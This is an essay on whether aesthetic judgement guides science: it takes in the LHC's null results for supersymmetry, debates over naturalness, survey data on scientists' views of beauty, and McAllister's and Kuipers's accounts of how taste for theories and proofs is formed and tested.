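In most supersymmetric theories, the LHC would produce partners in pairs. Each would decay into ordinary particles and the lightest partner, which would escape undetected. Physicists therefore look for collisions in which the visible particles seem to be missing some momentum. The teams that run ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors at the LHC, have found no convincing sign of supersymmetry.

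*Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) used collisions recorded up to 2023 and ruled out partners of the top quark with masses up to 1,060 GeV. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) also found no excess of events. It excluded charginos (partners of the W and Higgs bosons) up to 1,120 GeV and sleptons (partners of the electron and its relatives) up to 700 GeV. In some versions of the theory, the lightest partner would decay too, so no momentum would go missing. *Search for new physics using single-lepton events with high multiplicities of jets* (2026) tested one such version and excluded gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, up to 1,890 GeV.

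These are the best cases. The limits are weaker if the top quark's partner is only a little heavier than the lightest partner, because little energy is left for visible particles and the signal is easy to miss. For some of these small mass differences, the CMS Collaboration could exclude top partners only up to 500–540 GeV. More data will have to wait, because the LHC shut down in June for a major upgrade (Banks, 2026, *CERN says Large Hadron Collider has 'exceeded every expectation'*).

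Jeanty and Lee still find supersymmetry at these energies compelling, and compare its chances to those of rain on "a dry but still cloudy afternoon". *Can blind spots save neutralino dark matter in natural supersymmetry models?* (2026) also explains why the LHC has found no supersymmetric particles. It assumes many universes with different constants. In its model, gluinos lighter than about 2,200 GeV occur only in universes unlike ours, in which electric charge would not be conserved. This explanation deserves less credit than a prediction because it came after the null results, but it is testable, since in part of the model's range the upgraded LHC should be able to detect top partners.

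### Hossenfelder's argument

In *Lost in Math* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that physicists had pursued supersymmetry and naturalness for their beauty and that beauty had misled them. Her paper *Screams for Explanation* (2018) gives the technical argument against physicists' claim that a fine-tuned Higgs mass is *unlikely*. A number can be unlikely only relative to a probability distribution, which specifies how often each value occurs. Nobody has such a distribution for the constants of nature, because we can observe only one set of them.

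Physicists usually assume, often tacitly, that any value between about −1 and 1 is equally likely, in suitable units. Two numbers picked at random from that range will seldom agree to many digits. But one could equally assume a distribution only 10⁻¹⁴ wide, from which two numbers would typically agree to 14 digits. Hossenfelder calls the usual reasoning circular because it assumes its conclusion, that constants should be of ordinary size. Someone might reply that a width of 10⁻¹⁴ is itself fine-tuned, but that raises the question of how probable each distribution is, and so on without end.

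She also asks why physicists single out numbers when they judge how probable an assumption is. They adopt many other assumptions, such as the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics, only because these describe what we observe.

One of her examples is Tycho Brahe, who rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it did, the stars should appear to shift during the year, unless they were enormously far away. Brahe found such distances absurd and wrote of the need to preserve "some decent proportion". He could measure positions to about a sixtieth of a degree, but even the nearest star shifts by less than a sixtieth of that. He judged the distances unlikely without any statistics on stars. Once astronomers learned how stars form and spread out, these distances were unremarkable.

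Hossenfelder also counts three occasions in the history of physics on which an unnatural number pointed to new particles. In two of them, involving the positron and the rho meson, physicists noticed the problem only after the discovery. The third is the charm quark, which Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani predicted in 1970 to explain why certain decays are so rare, and which experimenters found in 1974. She weighs these against three failures of naturalness: the Higgs mass, the tiny energy of empty space, and a constant of the strong force that is inexplicably close to zero. She concludes that naturalness is merely an aesthetic criterion, though she admits that she too finds fine-tuning ugly.

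### Can naturalness survive without a distribution?

James Wells, a theorist at the University of Michigan, has given the most careful reply. Wells (2018), in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories*, picks two numbers *x* and *y* at random between 0 and 1 and looks at their difference. He measures the tuning by

*F* = (*x* + *y*)/|*x* − *y*|.

For *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.499, *F* is 999. The chance that *F* is at least some value *f* is 2/(*f* + 1), so a tuning this severe or worse happens one time in 500. A tuned pair is not strange in itself, because every exact pair of numbers is equally likely. But someone who defines the tuned region in advance should be surprised if a pair falls in it.

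Wells accepts that the true distribution may not be even, but argues that its exact shape matters less as the tuning becomes more extreme. More precisely, if no part of the distribution is more than *K* times as dense as an even one, the chance of landing in the tuned region is at most 2*K*/(*F* + 1). For a tuning of 10³⁴ to have a 50% chance, *K* would have to be at least 2.5 × 10³³. Wells says that a distribution with such a sharp peak would itself point to some undiscovered principle.

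Hossenfelder would answer that this still treats some distributions as more reasonable than others, and that no observation supports the preference. Wells has conceded much of this. In *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018), he insists that talk of naturalness has little to do with plausibility unless people state the distributions they assume. In his 2025 paper he adds that the whole problem depends on the constants being contingent, meaning they could have been different. If they are "just so", it makes no sense to call them improbable.

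Wells also argues that the Standard Model by itself contains no large masses that have to cancel, and that some ways of doing the calculation involve no large subtraction. The tuning is therefore a physical problem only if much heavier particles interact with the Higgs boson. Most physicists think such particles exist, but nobody has found any.

He thinks the null results are weaker evidence against supersymmetry than people suppose, because expecting it at the LHC was "more a hope rather than a rigorous theorem". Theorists had asked how heavy the partner particles could be before the tuning made them uncomfortable, which is about 1,000 GeV. He thinks they should have asked how heavy the partners would have to be before they were sure that such tuning could not occur in nature, which might be a million GeV.

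How much the LHC's failure to find partners should change someone's mind about supersymmetry therefore depends on how likely they thought it was to find them if the theory were true. Suppose two physicists each gave supersymmetry an even chance of being true. One thought that, if it were true, the LHC would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding partners by now, and the other thought 10 per cent. The first should now give supersymmetry a probability of about 17 per cent, and the second about 47 per cent.

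Other defenders treat naturalness as a guide that can fail. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), written as input for Europe's strategy for particle physics, cites the charm quark as a precedent and recommends testing naturalness at future colliders. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) regards the missing partners as an ordinary scientific disappointment. It argues that physicists spoke of a crisis because they had trusted naturalness far more than the physics could justify, believing we are entitled to a world without unexplained coincidences.

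Butterfield objects to Hossenfelder's book on similar grounds. He agrees with her that judgements of beauty depend on history and have no secure connection with truth, but he thinks most physicists already know this and use beauty only as a fallible rule of thumb.

Hossenfelder is right that nobody can calculate how unlikely the Higgs mass is, because we can observe only one universe. But naturalness could still be a useful guide, since a heuristic can be reliable even if nobody knows why it works. Physicists have made several arguments from naturalness, so we can check how often they succeed. By her count, one has led to a correct prediction and three have failed so far. Four cases are too few for much confidence, and she chose which to count, but this is a poor record for a principle that helped to motivate decades of searches.

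Physicists also had a better guide, a contradiction in the Standard Model. Without the Higgs boson, or something else that does the same job, the model's equations gave certain collisions a probability greater than 1 at energies of around 1,000 GeV. No one needs a sense of beauty or a distribution over constants to see that something has to change. The LHC's designers could therefore count on finding either the Higgs boson or something new. The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012, but the argument from naturalness, which concerned the same range of energies, has not succeeded there.

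### What working scientists think

A survey can test Butterfield's claim that physicists are modest about beauty. Spencer (2022), in *Beauty is truth*, reports on a study led by the sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan. In 2021 the researchers approached 22,840 scientists, mostly physicists and biologists, at 233 universities and institutes. The questionnaire was completed by 3,442 of them, a response rate of 15.2 per cent by the standard measure. Of these respondents, 1,345 were in India, 925 in the United Kingdom, 637 in Italy and 535 in the United States. The team also interviewed 215 scientists. To avoid attracting only people who care about beauty, they presented the project as a study of work and well-being.

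Most respondents said that they met with beauty in their work, and only 3 per cent found it in none of the places listed. They were much less sure that it indicates truth:

| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Beauty motivated me to pursue a scientific career | 62% |
| Beauty improves scientific understanding | 57% |
| Beauty gives me more confidence in my results | 42% |
| Beauty makes me think I am on the right road to truth | 35% |
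| Beauty leads me to think I should re-check my work | 13% |

Of the respondents, 34 per cent disagreed that mathematical beauty is a good indicator of scientific truth and 27 per cent agreed. Dirac's maxim had much less support, with 70 per cent of physicists rejecting it and 9 per cent accepting it.

These figures support Butterfield, but only about what physicists say they believe. One interviewee said that the idea of beauty as a guide to truth is so ingrained in physics that people use it to choose between competing theories without realising. The answers about confidence also suggest that beauty influences scientists more than their general opinions imply. More than three times as many respondents became more confident in a beautiful result as felt a need to check it again. Reber and his colleagues found the same tendency when people accepted symmetrical sums too readily, and a physicist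 who rejects Dirac's maxim may still have it.

About 85 per cent of the people approached for the survey did not take part, and *Aesthetic experiences and flourishing in science*, a paper from the same project, warns that physicists and biologists can't represent all scientists. The survey also recorded opinions, and nobody checked whether the results that respondents found beautiful were true more often than those they found ugly. One biologist said that more than 70 per cent of what his laboratory tries is never published, and that he still learns the truth from those "ugly sides".

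The researchers chose physics and biology because they expected scientists in the two fields to find different things beautiful, and they did. Asked what they associated with beauty in their work, 61 per cent of physicists chose symmetry and 68 per cent chose simplicity, compared with 29 and 43 per cent of biologists. Biologists were more likely to choose complexity, with 54 per cent choosing it compared with 37 per cent of physicists. Physicists have had great success with symmetrical theories and biologists rarely have, so each group may have come to admire what has worked in its own field.

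## Can a sense of beauty learn from past success?

In *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, the philosopher of science James McAllister (1996) argues that a scientific community gives each aesthetic property of theories a weight in proportion to the success of the current and recent theories that had it. Scientists then find a new theory beautiful to the extent that it has the heavily weighted properties. He calls this process the *aesthetic induction* and thinks scientists mostly carry it out without noticing. These properties include forms of symmetry and simplicity, whether people can picture what the theory describes, and whether it agrees with a world view such as determinism, on which the present state of things fixes the future.

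McAllister argues that scientists can learn which properties go with good theories only if they have a separate way of recognising a good theory. They do have one, because they can check whether a theory is consistent, fits the data and predicts new facts. Banks learn in a similar way when they look up which characteristics of past borrowers went with repayment and lend to new applicants who share them. A bank can do this without knowing why a characteristic matters, but it has to know who repaid.

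### Two styles of theory

Suppose that in each round physicists produce one theory that people can picture and one that is purely abstract, then test each theory by experiment and score it out of 10. The weight of each property is the average score of all the theories so far that had it. After round 3 the physicists turn to new problems, where theories that people can picture do badly.

| Round | Score of the picturable theory | Score of the abstract theory | Weight of picturability afterwards | Weight of abstractness afterwards |
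|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 9 | 3 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3 the physicists find the better theory more beautiful. In rounds 4, 5 and 6 they still find the picturable theory more beautiful, though it is now the worse one. The weights are equal going into round 7, and their taste doesn't favor the better theory again until round 8. It takes three failures to cancel three successes, so the longer a style has worked, the longer people will admire it after it stops working. McAllister allows that scientists may count recent successes more heavily. If these physicists considered only the last two rounds, their taste would mislead them only in round 4, but a single fluke would also sway them more easily.

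The recovery depends on somebody building abstract theories while they still look ugly. If everyone followed their taste from round 4 onwards and built only picturable theories, the average for those theories would fall towards 3 without reaching it, and abstractness would keep its old weight of 3. So the physicists would always prefer picturable theories and never learn that abstract ones would have scored 9.

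McAllister thinks a community in this position splits. Some scientists keep to their taste and accept theories that fit the data less well, while others ignore their taste and follow the data. He interprets a scientific revolution as the decision to abandon an established taste. Once the new theories succeed, scientists start to admire those theories' properties instead, and the cycle begins again.

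He gives the mechanical model as an example of a fashion that rose and fell. Newton's successors explained more and more phenomena by the motions of particles, and by 1884 Lord Kelvin was saying that the test of understanding a subject in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it. Physicists imagined rods, wheels and springs that would reproduce the behaviour of electricity and magnetism. The models became so intricate that James Clerk Maxwell and Hendrik Lorentz eventually did without them.

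McAllister makes a modest case for relying on the aesthetic induction. If some aesthetic property is associated with success, people who keep track of successes are at least as likely to find it as anyone else, and if none is, no method will find one. But he saw little evidence that scientists had found such a property in any field, and he concluded that most of their past preferences had eventually hindered them.

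### Four episodes from the history of science

McAllister tests his theory on four cases. He argues that Copernicus and Einstein satisfied the taste of their time, while Kepler and the founders of quantum theory went against it and succeeded because of their results. Blåsjö disputes all four cases.

In Ptolemy's astronomy, from the second century, a planet moved round a circle at a speed that was uniform only as seen from a point away from the circle's centre, called the *equant*. Copernicus removed the equant in 1543 without any clear gain in accuracy. The astronomer Erasmus Reinhold wrote on the title page of his copy that celestial motion is uniform and circular, or composed of such motions. He seems not to have minded that Copernicus had put the Sun at the centre. McAllister traces this taste for uniform circles to the success of Aristotle's natural philosophy, which agreed well with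 everyday experience.

Blåsjö objects that astronomers had used the equant successfully for some fourteen centuries, so by McAllister's theory they should have grown to like it. He adds that if Aristotle's success had shaped Copernicus's taste, Copernicus should have been equally attached to a stationary Earth at the centre of the universe, which was just as much a part of Aristotle's system.

A defender can reply to the second point that the central Earth was always the most disputed of Aristotle's principles, and that astronomers could treat the Earth's motion as a mere calculating device. On the first point, the defender can say that Ptolemy's theory contained both circles and equants, and its success didn't show which deserved the credit. That is true, but it makes the aesthetic induction much weaker, because if scientists may credit a success to whichever property they like, the induction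 can't predict what they will come to admire.

Einstein's theory of relativity began with a complaint about a lack of symmetry. When a magnet and a loop of wire move relative to each other, the same current flows in the wire whichever is regarded as moving. Yet the physics of 1905 explained the current one way for a moving magnet and another way for a moving wire. Einstein thought that only the relative motion should matter. Blåsjö points out that this went against Newton's idea of absolute space, which belonged to the most successful physics in history, so Einstein's taste was the opposite of what aesthetic induction from past success should have produced.

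The defender has a good answer for Einstein's special theory of relativity. In Newton's physics the laws are the same in every uniformly moving laboratory, so no experiment reveals how fast anything is moving through absolute space. Newton's predictions didn't depend on absolute velocity, so their success was no reason to believe in it. Their success did support the equivalence of moving laboratories, which Einstein extended to electricity and magnetism. He described relativity as the natural development of a line of thought that went back centuries. But the answer doesn't cover his general theory, in which he also hoped to do away with absolute acceleration. Newton's physics did need that idea, since people can feel an acceleration.

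Kepler's elliptical orbits offended some of his contemporaries. In 1607 the astronomer David Fabricius told him that giving up uniform circular motion seemed "the more absurd the more profoundly I think about it". Peter Crüger, a professor in Danzig, rejected Kepler's theory in 1624. Two years after Kepler published accurate planetary tables based on it, Crüger wrote, "I am no longer repelled by the elliptical form of the planetary orbits." McAllister takes this as a case of success overcoming taste. Blåsjö replies that ellipses might have repelled Crüger for other reasons, such as being hard to calculate with. The tables removed much of that difficulty, so the remark is consistent with either explanation. Someone who stops praising circles may also still prefer them but see no point in saying so.

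Planck and Einstein admitted that quantum theory made excellent predictions but disliked it because it left some events to chance. Erwin Schrödinger disliked the version that Werner Heisenberg had proposed in 1925, partly because nobody could picture what it described. By 1966 the historian Max Jammer called quantum theory a structure "of great beauty", and McAllister sees the contrast as proof that the theory's success had changed physicists' taste. Blåsjö answers that the later admirers were different people who liked different features of the theory, so nobody's standards need have changed.

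McAllister's claim is about communities, so a defender can say that the change came as younger physicists replaced older ones. But this defense works only if the younger physicists liked abstractness *because* it had succeeded. Heisenberg said that abstractness suited his way of thinking, and he presumably thought that way before quantum theory had any successes.

Blåsjö's most damaging objection is that McAllister defines aesthetic properties too broadly. McAllister counts any property that makes a theory seem fitting, and he also counts a theory's agreement with a world view. On this definition, almost any reluctance to accept a new theory is a matter of taste, and every case in which data overcame that reluctance counts as confirmation of McAllister's account.

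The historical cases therefore give much stronger support to the claim that taste is often conservative than to the claim that success reshapes it. Desmet offers another case in McAllister's favour, arguing that agreement with experiment can't by itself explain why British physicists in the 1920s preferred Einstein's theory of gravity to one by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. But this too is evidence only of what people preferred, not of how they came to prefer it. The survey of physicists and biologists has the same weakness, since people who already like symmetry may be more likely to become physicists. To show that success changes taste, someone would have to ask the same scientists to rate the same properties before and after a theory succeeded.

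Inglis and Aberdein summarise a different objection from Cain Todd, that if scientists' talk of beauty is really about a theory's success, it isn't about beauty. McAllister can reply that scientists call theories beautiful even while rejecting them. Schrödinger, for instance, called Lamarck's theory of evolution beautiful and elating, and regretted that it was wrong. Such remarks fit a taste that successes have shaped over a long time, because that taste can still favour a theory that scientists judge to be wrong.

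### Liking what one has seen before

In *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, the philosopher Kuipers suggests a psychological mechanism for the induction, the *mere-exposure effect*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like a tune, a drawing or an unfamiliar written character more after they have met it several times, at least until they get bored. Kuipers tested this informally by showing an audience of 30 the opening sequence of a Dutch television series. About half of them had hardly ever seen the programme, and 40 per cent of these found the sequence particularly beautiful, compared with 80 per cent of those who had seen it several times.

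With about 15 people in each group, that is roughly 6 people against 12. People who liked the opening may also have been more inclined to keep watching. But most of the regular viewers said they had come to like the opening more. They had also become more critical of the interviews in the series, so their growing pleasure in the opening did not come from growing respect for the programme.

If students come to like whatever they see most often, their taste may not track success. Suppose that two styles of theory succeed equally often, but textbooks contain four examples of the first for every one of the second. Students who judged each style by how often it succeeded would have no preference, but students who liked what they had seen most often would prefer the first. They would keep preferring it even if it began to fail, as long as their teachers kept teaching it. Successful theories do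 get more space in textbooks, so familiarity is a rough sign of success, but fashion, the influence of famous teachers and ease of explanation also affect what students see.

Kuipers therefore separates two processes that McAllister's term combines. Scientists grow fonder of a property that they keep meeting in successful theories, and they come to expect that the next theory with that property will succeed. Only the expectation can be right or wrong. Kuipers supposes that success strengthens scientists' liking for the property and delays their boredom with it, but he knew of no experiments that had tested this. He concludes that beauty can lead to the truth to the extent that the truth has the features we have come to like, and that scientists should treat beauty more cautiously than evidence.

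He also gives a reason why simplicity, at least, might be a good guide. Scientists have some freedom to choose which phenomena to group together and which concepts to describe them with, and they often choose the ones that make the resulting laws simple. Mathematicians have even more freedom, because they can pick their definitions. If so, simple truths are common partly because people have arranged their subjects to produce them.

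His account leaves out surprise, an important source of pleasure. He distinguishes results that people find beautiful because they fit established taste from results they find beautiful because they are surprising, but deals only with the first kind. Hardy listed unexpectedness among the qualities of a beautiful proof, and repeated exposure can't explain the appeal of something nobody has seen before.

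### What counts as success in mathematics

Physicists use experiments to judge which theories have succeeded. Mathematics has no experiments of this kind, so it isn't obvious what past successes could shape a mathematician's taste. In *Mathematical Beauty and the Evolution of the Standards of Mathematical Proof* (2005), McAllister extended his theory to mathematics by taking usefulness in solving problems as the measure of success.

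McAllister writes that for centuries mathematicians expected a proof to be short and simple enough to grasp in a single mental act. They thought that someone who couldn't hold all the steps in mind at once might doubt that they held together, and that only a proof grasped as a whole explained why the theorem was true. Short proofs solved many problems, and mathematicians came to find them beautiful. Then some theorems turned up for which nobody could find a short proof. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills an issue of a journal, and nobody has proved the four-colour theorem without a computer. McAllister compares such proofs to quantum theory, which also succeeded where the established style had failed and also struck people as ugly. He forecast that computer-assisted proofs would eventually change mathematicians' ideas of understanding and beauty, as quantum theory had changed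 those of physicists.

So far only part of this has happened. Nearly all mathematicians consider the four-colour theorem settled, McAllister notes, but many kept looking for a proof that did not need a computer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis met a similar response in November 2026. A computer had checked every step, but within days some mathematicians were planning a version that people could read. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is still the standard example of an ugly proof after half a century. Jammer praised quantum theory about forty years after Heisenberg's first paper, so mathematicians have already had longer than that to change their minds.

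McAllister's other example supports him better. Mathematicians at first recoiled from negative, irrational and imaginary numbers, and came to admire each as it proved useful. The functions without derivatives that horrified Hermite had a similar history. But people may also have got used to the new numbers, or come to understand them. Imaginary numbers, for example, gained a geometric meaning when mathematicians began to treat them as points in a plane, and a person can find a thing more attractive once it makes sense.

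The survey of 255 mathematicians is also a problem for McAllister. Inglis and Aberdein quote him as a leading proponent of the view that a proof seems beautiful mainly because it is easy to grasp, yet their participants' ratings of "beautiful" and "simple" were almost unrelated. He could answer that a difficult proof may still be easy to grasp as a whole once one has understood it, which is roughly how Blåsjö defines beauty.

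The harder problem is finding a measure of success that isn't itself a matter of taste:

- Truth won't do for proofs, because every correct proof establishes its theorem. If each one scores full marks, every property of proofs gets the same weight and nobody learns anything.
- Understanding differs from proof to proof, but mathematicians judge it partly by a feeling, and the students who rated Cantor's proof showed how little that feeling may have to do with actual understanding.
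- Prizes and praise are easy to count, but committees award them partly for beauty, so a taste that followed them would only be learning from itself.
- Fruitfulness is the best candidate. A method either leads to further theorems or doesn't, although the number also depends on how many people use it.

Mathematicians can test their sense of beauty on conjectures, because some turn out false. McAllister's book quotes Roger Penrose as saying that when he had two guesses about the solution to a problem, the more attractive one often turned out to be true. A mathematician could learn from a record of such guesses if she wrote it down instead of relying on memory.

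Ulianov Montaño tried to repair the aesthetic induction for mathematics in his doctoral thesis, *Beauty in mathematics* (University of Groningen, 2010), which Kuipers supervised. The thesis aims to explain statements such as "Cantor's diagonal proof is elegant". His later book, *Explaining Beauty in Mathematics*, treats the aesthetic as a process in which a person's response depends on the history of the subject and on what she knows, as well as on properties of the theorem.

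Montaño's approach deals with two things that a simple count of successes does not explain. First, a judgement can change in minutes. A mathematician who dislikes Riemann's functional equation may admire it as soon as she sees it written as *ξ*(*s*) = *ξ*(1 − *s*), though its record of success has not changed. Second, some preferences hardly change at all. Physicists' enthusiasm for mechanical models rose and fell, but people have admired symmetry and simplicity in most periods. Either these properties have always gone with success, or people like them for unrelated reasons, such as being easy to take in. The drawback of the approach is that the more a judgement depends on context, the harder it is to predict what a given mathematician will find beautiful, or whether she will be right.

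### What feedback a mathematician's taste receives

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to settle their differences about when to trust experts' quick judgements. Kahneman was known for his work on the errors of intuition, and Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions under pressure. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't, however experienced they are.

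Mathematics is about as regular as an environment can be, in the sense that a theorem never stops being true. Whether aesthetic properties go along with truth or importance in a regular way is another matter, and the feedback varies enormously with what the mathematician is judging:

| Judgement | When she learns the answer | What distorts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a step in a proof will work | Hours or days | She never tests the steps she rejected |
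| Whether a small conjecture is true | Days or weeks | She may check an attractive one less strictly |
| Whether a problem is worth taking on | Years | Effort and luck affect the outcome as well as the choice |
| Whether a new result will matter | Decades | Admiration attracts people, who help to make it matter |

How quickly a mathematician finds out whether her guesses were right determines how much she can learn from them in a career. Suppose she makes 200 small guesses a year based on beauty, each either right or wrong. If her taste were worthless and she had an even chance each time, she would get 120 or more right in only about 3 years out of 1,000, so such a year would be evidence that her taste had some value. Now suppose she takes on a major problem every two years, and it takes ten years to find out whether the choice was good. After twenty years she knows how six of her choices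 turned out. Even if her taste were worthless and each choice had an even chance of turning out well, she would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least four successes, and she might easily conclude that her judgement was excellent.

Weinberg's racehorse trainer is much better placed. He sees the result of every race within minutes, and a horse doesn't run faster because he admires it. A mathematician who admires a new theory may recruit students to it, and their theorems will seem to prove her right. Kahneman and Klein cite an extreme example of such feedback from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. A doctor in the early twentieth century had a reputation for spotting typhoid in patients before they had any symptoms. He diagnosed it by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them.

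Colleagues give prompt feedback in seminars, referees' reports and conversation, but a young mathematician learns from it only whether they like her idea. If she adjusts her taste to their reactions, it will come to agree with theirs, and she may mistake that agreement for a sign that both are right. The one line about *Proofs from THE BOOK* that raised pure mathematicians' opinion of a proof suggests how easily this could happen.

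Kahneman and Klein also warned that people's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right, and that a professional with real skill at some parts of a job may not notice where that skill stops. This warning applies to every row of the table. A mathematician with a well-trained sense of which step to try next may therefore feel just as sure when predicting which theories people will be using in fifty years.
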